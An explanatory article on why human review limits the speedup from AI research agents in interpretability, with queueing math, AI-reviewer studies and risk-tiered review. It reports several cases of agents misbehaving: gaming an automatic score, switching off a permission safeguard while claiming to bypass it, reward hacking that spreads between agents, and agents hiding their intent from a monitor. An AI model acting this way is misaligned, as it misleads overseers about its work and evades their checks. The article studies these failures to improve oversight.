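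The agent also learned to optimize for the automatic score. For one feature, it tested four theories, then reworded its explanation 45 times for a gain of 2% without investigating further. In several other runs, it found a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. A good score therefore did not guarantee a label that a careful person would accept, and the researchers found the 38% only by reading the labels themselves.

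However, reviewers' judgement is also hard to check, because a feature has no official explanation to compare it with. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) describes a human test with right answers. Five medical experts read a feature's label and a passage, and predicted whether the feature would fire. Their combined predictions were right for 27 of 30 passages, and in the other three the feature fired when they had predicted it wouldn't. The features came from the sixty with the best automatic scores, so 90% is probably close to the best case. The test also measures only whether a label predicts when a feature fires, so it would miss the seven labels in Parkhamchuk and Payne's sample that failed to describe a feature's effect on the output.

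### What "reviewed by a human" is worth

The phrase "reviewed by a human" could mean that someone read a report, or that someone spent three hours rerunning the code. It is therefore not very informative without details of what the reviewer did, such as whether they read the code or reran it, on how much of the data, and for how long. In Bai and colleagues' study, even the more thorough kind of review missed at least 51 of the issues that the AI reviewer raised, though some of those are open to dispute.

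A verdict also depends partly on the reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Bai and colleagues had one reviewer per project, so they couldn't measure how often their experts would have disagreed. A second reader who works independently can at least reveal disagreement. In *From Input to Output* (2026), for example, two researchers rated the same feature explanations without seeing each other's ratings or the automatic scores. But adding a second reader doubles the time researchers spend on review.

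To measure how much human review catches, researchers would have to plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which machine-learning researchers look for errors planted in an agent-written paper. One group has the paper and code, and the other also has an AI system that answers questions about the project. This design avoids the main weakness of Bai and colleagues' comparison because the errors are known in advance.

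The timings also have gaps. Bai and colleagues timed reviews of whole projects, most of them about a circuit or how a model represents something. No published study seems to have timed a researcher checking one feature label, although agents produce more of these than any other kind of result. Parkhamchuk and Payne report the cost of their agent, $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, but not the hours they spent judging labels. There also seems to be no measurement of how long it takes to review a claim about what a single attention head does, a result that a reviewer can only confirm by training a model again, or a claim that a model has no hidden goal.

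A few hours of review would almost certainly be too little for that last kind of claim. The nearest figure is the "days" that Kirgis and colleagues needed for each paper. If review took two working days, or 16 hours, and generation had originally taken 20 hours, the speedup could be at most 2.3 times.

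## What happens when findings arrive faster than they are reviewed

Amdahl's law deals with the time one finding takes. A team whose agents run all week also has to consider how fast findings arrive, because they keep coming whether or not anyone is free to review them. The arrival rate is the number of findings agents report in a week. Review capacity is the number the team can review in a week, and the backlog is the reported findings that nobody has reviewed yet.

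### How the backlog grows

If agents report λ findings a week and the team can review μ, and λ is the larger, the backlog after t weeks is:

B(t) = B(0) + (λ − μ) × t

The backlog grows by the same amount every week and never levels off.

If a team sets aside 30 hours a week for review and each finding takes 2.2 hours, it can review 13.6 findings a week. If its agents report 40 a week, the backlog grows by 26.4 a week and reaches about 264 after ten weeks. Clearing it would take about 19 more weeks, even if the agents stopped reporting new findings. The table covers other arrival rates.

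| Findings reported per week | Findings reviewed per week | Backlog after ten weeks | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | none |
| 20 | 13.6 | 64 | 5 weeks |
| 40 | 13.6 | 264 | 19 weeks |
| 80 | 13.6 | 664 | 49 weeks |

The first row is a little optimistic because it is based on findings arriving evenly. If they arrive at random and review times vary a lot, a backlog forms even below capacity. In the simplest queue model, the average backlog is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the arrival rate divided by review capacity. At 13 findings a week, just under the team's limit, the average backlog is about 20 findings, or a week and a half of work.

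Agents can easily exceed 40 results a week. In *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), an agent working to improve a method for predicting another model's decisions ran 78 experiments in about 25.5 hours, or one every 20 minutes. This team would need almost six weeks to review them all at 2.2 hours each, though nobody would do that, and the agent itself discarded more than 45. How quickly results arrive for review then depends on how much an agent filters out before reporting, and reviewers have to trust that filter.

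The number of reviewed findings in the table stops rising at 13.6. Beyond that point, faster agents only give reviewers more findings to choose from. This helps if the team can tell which findings most deserve review. If it picks at random, reviewing 13.6 findings out of 80 is no more useful than reviewing 13.6 out of 20. Agents can also use their extra speed to make each finding quicker to check, which raises review capacity. Goodfire has its agent keep the code, results and notes for each experiment in one labelled notebook, partly for this reason.

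### Waiting, dropping and thinner review

A team that can't keep up can let findings wait, drop some of them, or spend less time on each.

Findings have piled up in software security. Anthropic reports that one of its models found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in the first weeks of a project to look for them, and that how fast people can patch the flaws now limits defence. Interpretability findings that wait for review can also go out of date, since developers may replace a model within 19 weeks.

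Dropping findings wastes computing power but takes little of the researchers' time. With 40 arriving each week, the team would drop about 26. It might lose something important, but it would at least know how many findings it had never looked at.

Less thorough review is harder to notice than a backlog. To review all 40 findings in 30 hours, the team could spend only 45 minutes on each. The backlog would disappear and the count of reviewed findings would almost triple, so review would no longer look like a bottleneck, even though each finding would get only about a third as much time as before. The first errors reviewers missed would probably be those they can find only by rerunning code.

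### A company that doubled its output

Nobody seems to have tracked an interpretability team as its findings began to outpace review, and the best field measurement comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the shared code. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

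Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare them with colleagues whose AI use had not changed. They measured how each developer's monthly output changed after starting, then subtracted the colleagues' change over the same months. If the colleagues' output rose by 10%, only a rise beyond 10% counted towards the effect of AI.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The researchers' main estimate of AI's effect is smaller, a factor of 1.46, and two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% to 18%. Reviewers faced the extra pull requests whatever the cause. The company's total volume of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled.

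| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had a fixed capacity for careful review, and that the extra pull requests got a quick approval or no human review at all. The shares and the growth in volume together imply that about nine times as many pull requests as before went without any human review. But a silent approval can follow a careful reading, and He and colleagues didn't measure how long people spent on each review.

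Work queued up at first. In 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests came to take at least 66 hours from first commit (the first saved change) to merging, but that figure fell in early 2026. Among pull requests that received a commented review, the same measure rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because fewer changes went through careful review, which remained slower than before the surge.

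AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. This is elapsed time, not hours of work, and AI-written changes may have been harder in ways the comparison did not account for. But the result is no evidence that people can review an agent's work faster than a colleague's.

### What a flat revert rate can show

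Reverts, which are changes that cancel earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. They should have become more common if thinner review had let many more bad changes through. Developers also did not follow their AI-written changes with a disproportionate number of bug fixes.

The flat share of reverts among pull requests is decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If silent approvals had let through many changes that broke the product within days, that share should have risen. But the number of bad changes can grow even when the share stays flat. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times the old level, and the share stayed flat because the number of other pull requests grew faster. Reverts also don't capture code that works today but is hard to maintain, or bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

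Even if quality did hold up, the figures don't show why. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the old human reviews may not have prevented many reverts in the first place. If human review was catching little, an interpretability team could cut it without a replacement. But if AI reviewers made up for it, the team would need AI reviewers that work as well on experiments as they do on code.

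A revert also requires someone to notice a problem. Faulty code may crash, fail a test or prompt a customer complaint, but a wrong description of an attention head can stay in a database for years because no program depends on it. Goodfire has pointed out that research has no equivalent of a test suite, which is a problem after review as well as before it.

Zhong and colleagues' experiments show that a failure in interpretability may be hard to notice. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule that depended on a few of ten listed attributes. Because they had planted the rules, they could test whether an interpretability tool identified the attributes that mattered. On the car-buying models, scores based on sparse autoencoder features did no better than chance.

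Yet an AI system that received the output of a tool based on these features correctly predicted the decisions of models trained without explanations 74.9% of the time, compared with 75.0% without the tool. A researcher who saw only the first number would have no reason to withdraw anything. Finding the problem took either a planted rule or a comparison without the tool. So if an interpretability team withdrew very few findings, its findings may have been sound, or nobody may have run a test that could show otherwise.

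### From more code to more releases

Counting merged pull requests can hide a bottleneck, so it helps to look at what reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

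With all the AI tools in the study, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code as before and made 2.8 times as many commits. They worked on 1.5 times as many projects but made only 1.3 times as many releases, which are packaged versions for people to use.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains at each stage. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI-boosted output and the human effort that follows it is 0.25, so one is a poor replacement for the other. In their model, if 1% more input to a stage normally raises its output by 0.9%, even unlimited input multiplies that output by only about 2.2 when human effort stays the same. The model treats unreviewed AI output as worthless, so it assumes the fourth premise of the Amdahl argument and can't be evidence for it.

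Their estimate is lower than the minimum of 0.5 that Kwa inferred from merged code at Anthropic. The two may differ partly because code is merged before some of the human work that goes into a release. In the earlier example with agents 50 times faster, the overall speedup is 8.5 under Amdahl's law, 12.9 at an elasticity of 0.25, and 19.5 at an elasticity of 0.5.

Review is only one step between a commit and a release. Developers also have to decide what to build, test it and judge when it is ready, and they may put more into each release instead of releasing more often. Demirer and colleagues had only indirect measures of quality, but across four app marketplaces they found more new apps and no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. Either the extra apps were not very good or people had not found them yet. Similarly, an interpretability team's agents could report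 many more findings without its researchers using any more of them than before.

### Does unreviewed work hold up later work?

Goodfire calls unreviewed output "validation debt" and distinguishes two kinds. The debt is deep when agents write software too complex for people to understand, because people then have to keep relying on agents to fix or extend it. Goodfire considers unreviewed experiments shallow debt because researchers can pursue related questions without having checked them. If so, a backlog of 264 findings is wasteful but fairly harmless.

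Goodfire reasons that research questions depend less on one another than engineering tasks do, and for many findings this seems right. If an agent mislabels one feature in a dictionary of 131,072, a researcher can still study the others, and a team that never reads the label loses very little.

However, the claim fails when one experiment builds on another, as happens in Goodfire's own work. Goodfire says its researchers often launch several follow-up experiments in parallel right after a first one succeeds. If the first success came from a bug, the follow-ups may all be investigating the bug.

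*Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a proposal for studying how people can direct research agents, describes a small case of this. Its author asked an agent to find a way around an automatic permission system in a coding tool. The agent reported success, and the author told it to refine the attack. A few exchanges later, the author became suspicious, searched the agent's long output and found that it had switched the system off instead of getting around it, so there had been no working attack to refine. The mistake wasted only a few exchanges because the author was following along, but an agent working alone for a week could have built much more on the false result.

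An agent that checks its own work can repeatedly miss the same gap. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, describes an agent whose checking program reported that all 41 runs were complete. Four planned experiments were missing from the schedule, so the program did not check for them. The agent relied on the same program in its later reviews and did not add the missing experiments.

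Neither case comes from interpretability, but a commenter on *Human-Guided Agentic Research* who does interpretability with agents reports the same problem. In the commenter's experience, agents quickly turn a single result into a general rule, and a wrong rule can spoil all the work that follows or close off a promising direction. This is one person's account, and the commenter doesn't say how often it happens. The risk of losing a promising direction is still worth taking seriously, because if an agent wrongly reports that a method doesn't work, researchers may never return to it, and no later experiment will expose the mistake.

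In Zhong and colleagues' project, each improvement started from methods that had scored well earlier, so the agent could have built on a lucky result. The final version beat the best existing method by only one to two percentage points, mostly within the margin of error. But the researchers tested each improvement on kinds of decisions the agent had not used during development, and the small gains carried over. The later work therefore built on results that had been checked, though no person had reviewed them one by one.

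An unchecked mistake can do more damage the longer it waits for review. In the example with 40 findings a week, a finding reported at the end of week ten waits 19 weeks if the team reviews findings in order. Agents report about 770 more in that time, and any that rely on it inherit its mistakes. As Liang's argument about long tasks implies, a longer chain of findings is also more likely to contain a mistake.

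Agents that share their work can build such chains quickly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents posted findings to a shared forum, exchanged code and did 800 hours of work in five days. An automatic test scored their submissions, which gave them some protection against building on a bad idea. But when the researchers tried one of the best ideas on a production-scale model, it improved the result by only half a point, within the noise. The researchers suspect that they applied the idea poorly, but anyone who had already built on it at that scale would have had to go back and check.

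## Using AI systems as reviewers

A team might be able to multiply its reviewers by using AI systems, contrary to the premise that it can't. In a November 2025 talk, Tan argued that automation won't advance interpretability unless researchers also automate some of the evaluation, but added that they don't yet know how to evaluate an AI evaluator. This is hard partly because people disagree about the right answers, for instance about what it means for a finding to generalise. Several groups, including Tan's, have since tested AI reviewers by planting errors in scientific papers, but there is still little work on AI review of interpretability research beyond the study by Bai and colleagues.

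### Critics and reruns

The simplest AI reviewer is a critic agent that reads another agent's report on a finished experiment, ideally with the code and logs, and lists errors, weak methods and limitations. Goodfire describes using such a critic. A critic can notice from the report alone that a conclusion contradicts the numbers, as with the circuit that scored −4.2%. If it has the code, it can also notice that the agent never ran an ablation it reported. It can't notice an experiment that the agent ran but left out of everything it handed over.

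A critic can also watch the experiment as it runs. Goodfire attaches one to Claude Code through hooks, which run another program at set points in the agent's work. The critic can then interrupt a shortcut, such as inventing data, before any follow-up experiment relies on the result. It can also see failed runs that a report might leave out. Alternatively, a researcher can chat with the critic about a session another model is running, and Goodfire shows GPT-5 finding an error in Claude Sonnet 4's experiment code this way. Goodfire gives examples but no detection rates, and a critic that only reads the session often can't tell whether a plausible number is right.

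A separate agent can check the number by rerunning the code, as one did for the acronym study. Bai and colleagues then have another agent compare the new results and conclusions with the original ones and check that the first agent didn't invent anything. Reruns catch missing files, broken code and undisclosed choices about which data to use. But a rerun that follows a flawed plan will reproduce the flaw. And although Bai and colleagues told their agent to copy and run the exact code, it sometimes ran only certain functions or changed the copy without saying so.

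A rerun also needs good records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A team can fix this more easily internally, because it can make its own agents save both seeds and traces.

An AI reviewer that can run code won't necessarily do so. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, Claude Code wrote no scripts and found 28.8% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. With the same model and tools but detailed instructions, it wrote 21 scripts and found 61.0%. Even then, it never looked up a cited paper, although it could have.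 A team that wants a particular check done on every finding should therefore make it a required step in the system.

### What people still have to do

If AI review cut the human time per finding from 2.2 hours to 0.7, the speedup ceiling would rise from 10.1x to 31.7x in the example where generation used to take 20 hours. This reduction in human time is an assumption, since nobody has measured it.

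| Human review | Average hours per finding | Speedup ceiling | Findings reviewed in 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of everything | 2.2 | 10.1 | 13.6 |
| Shorter review after an AI review | 0.7 | 31.7 | 42.9 |
| The same, plus a full review of one finding in ten | 0.92 | 24.1 | 32.6 |

A team that receives 40 findings a week could now keep up, or nearly keep up if it also gave some of them a full review. The AI review can run while the researcher works on something else. If the steps ran one after another instead, with agents 50 times faster and half an hour of AI review, each finding would take 1.6 hours and the speedup would be 13.9. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the most expensive reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues tested cost $2.41 per paper in model use.

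It is less clear whether 0.7 hours, or 42 minutes, is enough. MechEvalAgent raised 118 issues in thirty projects, or about four per project. If a researcher spends ten minutes deciding whether each one is real, that takes about 40 of those minutes. Another AI reviewer, OpenAIReview, made 19 comments per paper with its best model when Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. Users of its public version liked 407 comments and disliked 283, and the largest group of disliked comments pointed to problems that weren't there. Only 2.5% of comments received a vote, so these votes are a rough guide at best.

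AI reviewers' complaints about mathematics need more checking than most of their other comments. On papers without planted errors, Zubeldia and colleagues judged fewer than 10% of most reviewers' complaints clearly false. But among the stronger systems' complaints about mathematics, they judged 30% clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

The researcher also has to look for what the AI reviewer doesn't mention. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system pointed out that it was missing. An interpretability agent that leaves failed runs out of its report makes the same kind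 of omission.

People also seem better than AI systems at judging whether a conclusion goes too far. In Bai and colleagues' study, the 20 issues that only human reviewers found were mostly about interpretation and scope. Among the comments on machine-learning papers that Nguyen and colleagues grouped by subject, people wrote 39% of the total but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as its novelty. So the 42 minutes are probably best spent checking what is missing and whether the conclusion goes too far, with reruns and arithmetic left to the AI.

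### When reviewers make the same mistakes

If one AI reviewer misses 20% of errors, adding another looks like an easy improvement. Two independent reviewers that each miss 20% will both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they make exactly the same mistakes, they will both miss 20%, and the second reviewer has added nothing. In general, when each misses a fraction m, the fraction that both miss is:

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

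Here r is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the reviewers always miss the same errors.

Zubeldia and colleagues measured r, the correlation between two reviewers' misses, at between 0.2 and 0.54 for pairs of reviewer set-ups on the astrophysics papers. At those values, two reviewers that each miss 20% of errors would both miss the same 7% to 13%. For numerical errors, the correlation between two of the strongest systems was only about 0.04, which is encouraging, although there were only 45 such errors.

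Nguyen and colleagues ran OpenAIReview with six different models. The best found 71.6% of planted errors, and the six together found 83.3%. If their misses had been independent, the six together would have missed only about 0.7% of the errors, instead of 16.7%. The researchers checked 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, two invalid and five ambiguous. Invalid or ambiguous errors could therefore account for much of the 16.7%, so the models' misses may overlap less than they appear to.

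Correlated mistakes do more damage when a team treats agreement as proof. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to label the relation between pairs of sentences, for example whether the second follows from the first. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. For k judges, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

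k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With nine judges, this gives 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. People disagree about many of the sentence pairs, so an answer marked wrong could still be reasonable. Even so, a safety assessment that counted nine such verdicts as nine independent pieces of evidence would be badly overconfident.

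Using models from different developers helps only partly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove their shared errors. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.36 to 0.39 when they differed only in training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Litvak found that running the same model three times turned up no additional errors.

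A team should usually pool the problems that its AI reviewers raise instead of having the reviewers vote. A vote would discard an error that only one reviewer noticed, while pooling raised the number of errors Litvak's systems found from 71 to 93. However, a person then has to read a longer list, which includes every reviewer's false alarms.

### What 45 scientists thought of AI reviews

Planted errors may not resemble real ones, so expert ratings of AI reviews of ordinary research are useful. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, along with their published reviews. They had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts, with access to supplementary files and any submitted code. Over 469 hours, 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms from the human and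 AI reviews. They judged whether each criticism was correct and, if so, whether it was significant and had enough evidence.

Experts rated 82% to 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper. But the correct AI criticisms were more often significant. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review. Of these, 81.8% were correct, about the same share as for the AI criticisms that human reviewers had also made. The other 18.2% would have had the authors looking for a problem that didn't exist or wasn't clear.

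The AI reviewers repeated one another much more than the human reviewers did. Kim and colleagues compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in another, and counted a match when both made the same point about the same part of the paper. Criticisms from two AI reviewers matched in 20.9% of pairs, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers.

This sixfold difference is partly due to length. AI reviews could contain at most five criticisms and averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8, and each match is a smaller share of the possible pairs when the lists are longer. About a quarter of one human reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in another's. If human reviews had been as short as the AI ones and matched at that rate, around 6% of possible pairs would have matched, making the difference closer to threefold. Two good reviewers will also often find the same real flaw,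 so matching criticisms aren't necessarily shared mistakes.

Still, the repetition limits what a panel of AI reviewers can add. One AI reviewer covered about 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms. Three covered 46%, compared with the 61% expected if they had been independent. An AI reviewer and a human matched on only 5.1% of pairs, so a person and an AI are likely to find a wider range of problems than two AIs.

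The scientists' comments suggest how to divide the work. Their most common complaint was that AI reviewers didn't know what was normal in a field. One AI reviewer criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing details that the collaboration routinely keeps internal. The scientists also often complained that the AI reviewers said something was missing when the paper contained it. But they praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and reading the submitted code, and one scientist admitted to rarely reading code because it takes so long. Code matters even more in interpretability, where it usually contains the whole experiment.

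The study also shows why Tan's question about evaluating the evaluator is hard. A second expert rated 908 of the criticisms, and the two experts agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time. Because experts rated most criticisms correct, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. They agreed on significance only 60% of the time.

### When agents learn what the reviewer accepts

An AI reviewer can also affect the agents whose work it reviews. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. In the main experiments with teams, agents could see their teammates' earlier submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted them. Only 4% of agents that saw only honest work cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted.

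An AI reviewer that read the submissions approved only one of 172 cheats, but this didn't fully stop the cheating. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 cheated anyway. Nearly all of those 59 had seen it marked as rejected, but the rejected code still showed them a way to pass.

In interpretability, a reviewer's mistakes may spread beyond single findings. If a reviewer accepts a circuit with an unjustified threshold, other agents that can read the accepted work may use the same threshold. The spread may be weaker in interpretability, because every task in these experiments was a programming problem and interpretability agents rarely have a test as clear-cut as Vaid's to pass. It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

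As a precaution, a team could keep rejected work out of the shared record, which Vaid suggests testing, and start each finding in a new conversation. Agents that had seen a cheat get accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. The rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. It also seems unwise to train agents to satisfy their reviewer. In earlier research that Vaid cites, agents trained with a monitor's verdict as part of their reward kept cheating but hid their intentions.

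### Calibrating an AI reviewer

To know how far to trust an AI reviewer, a team has to measure how often it misses errors and how often it raises false alarms. The team can plant errors in copies of findings that have already been thoroughly reviewed, for example by cutting the evaluation to twenty examples, reporting a number from the wrong run or deleting the failed runs. The reviewer then checks the altered copies, which give a detection rate for each kind of error, and the originals, which give a false alarm rate.

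The main difficulty is choosing realistic errors. Models found nearly every error in Litvak's first set, and making harder ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues used one model to write the errors and another to filter them, and warn that models may notice such errors more easily than the ones experts care about. Several tests of this method now exist, but they used scientific papers. No published study seems to have planted errors in interpretability projects, with their code and logs, and measured how many an AI reviewer found.

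A team can also have people re-review a random sample, which tests the reviewer on errors its agents really make. The sample has to include findings that the AI reviewer passed, or its misses will never show up. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to use such a sample to correct an AI's overall results. For findings, the correction is:

true share flawed = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

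Sensitivity is the share of flawed findings that the AI flags, and specificity is the share of sound findings that it passes. If a reviewer with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 25% of findings, about 21% of all findings are flawed. Kim and colleagues corrected in the same way for errors by the AI system that matched criticisms in their study, after checking it against 164 human-labelled pairs.

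*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the AI judge is weak. For a judge with 60% sensitivity and 55% specificity, the correction would estimate that 13% of findings are flawed if the judge flags 47% of them, but 33% if it flags 50%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested related corrections on five real datasets, with human labels for a random 5% to 40% of items. None of this work used interpretability findings, and the correction estimates only how many findings are flawed, not which ones.

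With a small sample, it also takes a long time to learn reliably how often the AI reviewer misses flaws. A team that produces 40 findings a week and fully re-reviews four of them will have re-reviewed 40 after ten weeks. Even if the team finds no flaws that the AI reviewer missed, the true share of findings with a missed flaw could still be as high as 7%. It could be higher if people missed the same flaws, and the human reviewers in Bai and colleagues' study found only 63% of the known issues.

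Choosing a reviewer from a different model family than the agent that did the work is the easiest precaution, but it doesn't measure anything by itself. The planted-error studies support this choice indirectly, since different models found partly different errors. In interpretability, the evidence is Goodfire's example of GPT-5 correcting Claude Sonnet 4. Bai and colleagues suggest trying a mix of models next.

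## Matching the depth of review to the stakes

A team can also lower its average review time by reviewing some findings less thoroughly. In the Amdahl argument, review time per finding does not fall, but few people would spend 2.2 hours on a label that only helps a researcher choose which feature to look at next. In risk-tiered review, a team sorts its findings into risk tiers by how serious a mistake would be and sets a depth of review for each tier.

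### When review is worth its cost

Let q be the chance that a finding is wrong, d the chance that review catches the error, L the loss if the team uses the wrong finding uncorrected, and c the cost of review. L and c are in hours of work. Without review, the expected loss is q × L. With review, it falls to q × (1 − d) × L, but the team also pays c. Review is therefore worthwhile when:

q × d × L > c

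*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) uses the same comparison to model how readers choose between trusting an academic paper and verifying it. If q is 0.3, d is 0.6 and c is 2.2 hours, a full review is worth doing when L, the time a mistake would waste, exceeds 2.2/0.18, or about 12 hours. That is about a day and a half of someone's work.

The values of c and d come from the human reviewers in Bai and colleagues' study. The value of q is a guess, and it depends on what counts as wrong. Of the feature labels that Parkhamchuk and Payne checked, 38% failed but only 4% were factually wrong. If checking a label takes ten minutes, the check is worthwhile when the loss from a wrong label exceeds 44 minutes at the 38% rate, or about seven hours at the 4% rate.

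A team can also drop a finding, just as Kuhle's readers can ignore a paper. In the example, a finding that would lose the team 12 hours if wrong has to be worth about five hours if right, or the team does better not to use it. If more findings pass the test than the team has time to review, it should start with those where an hour of review saves the most, ranking them by q × d × L / c.

Factories have a similar rule for incoming parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains statistician W. Edwards Deming's version, which assumes that inspection catches every defect. A factory should inspect every part if the defect rate is higher than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of a failure, and otherwise inspect none. In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every circuit it bought, although only 0.015% were faulty and testing saved money only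 above a defect rate of 1%. By the same logic, a team should review either all or none of the findings it can't tell apart, unless it runs out of time.

However, Deming's rule assumes that a faulty part makes the finished product fail its test. A wrong finding often causes no visible failure, so L has to include all the work that people and agents build on it before anyone notices the error. This makes L larger than it first appears and harder to estimate.

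### Three tiers for interpretability

The rule also applies to each extra step of review. Suppose that a quick half-hour look catches 30% of errors and a full review catches 60%. With q at 0.3, the quick look is worth doing when L exceeds 5.6 hours. Continuing to a full review takes another 1.7 hours and catches another 30% of errors, so it is worth doing when L exceeds 18.9 hours. Findings therefore get no review, a quick look or a full review, depending on L.

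No published scheme seems to set the depth of review for interpretability findings by their stakes. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write that the field has no standard system for auditing experiments at all, and call for researchers to develop shared guidelines. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) grades claims, but by the strength of their causal evidence. The closest proposal is for agents' research in general. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, suggests automated checks for some results, human review of random samples and flagged items for others, and full review for high-stakes claims. A version for interpretability could look like this:

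| Tier | Findings | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Labels and leads that only suggest where to look next | None, apart from a random sample |
| Building block | Findings that other experiments rely on | Half an hour each |
| Release | Findings that support a decision to release a model | Full review, often by two people |

Scripts can test exploratory labels, and an AI reviewer can read them all cheaply. One useful test is to run the labelling pipeline on a network with random weights. Lan and colleagues note that automated labelling can produce sensible-looking features even from such a network, so a label's score means little unless it beats the random network's scores.

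Half an hour is too short to rerun most experiments on a building block. A reviewer could still compare the plan with the report, check that the main number came from the right experiment, and read the results of the control tests the agent was required to run. Those tests should include different prompt formats, because a circuit's behaviour can change considerably with the format.

Developers already report findings about a model's internals in system cards, the documents that describe their tests of a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 cites interpretability analyses as a sign that the model knows its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 includes its analyses of the model's internals in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment. A mistake in these analyses could mislead the company about how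 far to trust its other safety tests.

A full review of findings like these has to try other reasonable measures as well as rerun the original one. Lan and colleagues describe an imaginary audit of a study of a medical model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the study's main plots on new prompts and get similar effects. But the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors instead measure how strongly the model favours "urgent" over "non-urgent", several supposedly important components have almost no effect or a negative one, and the central claim fails.

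Some release findings summarise thousands of smaller judgements. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the Mythos 5.2 card as reporting that in 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internals linked a belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made. For this figure, an investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript and a judge model scores it. A reviewer could score a random sample of transcripts without seeing the judge's scores, and should also ask what the figure implies for the release. cheema mainly complains that the card gives little information about how much the belief changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

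A second reviewer is often worth the time in this tier. If two people each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%, and the second review saves more time on average than it takes once L exceeds about 31 hours.

### How much time the tiers save

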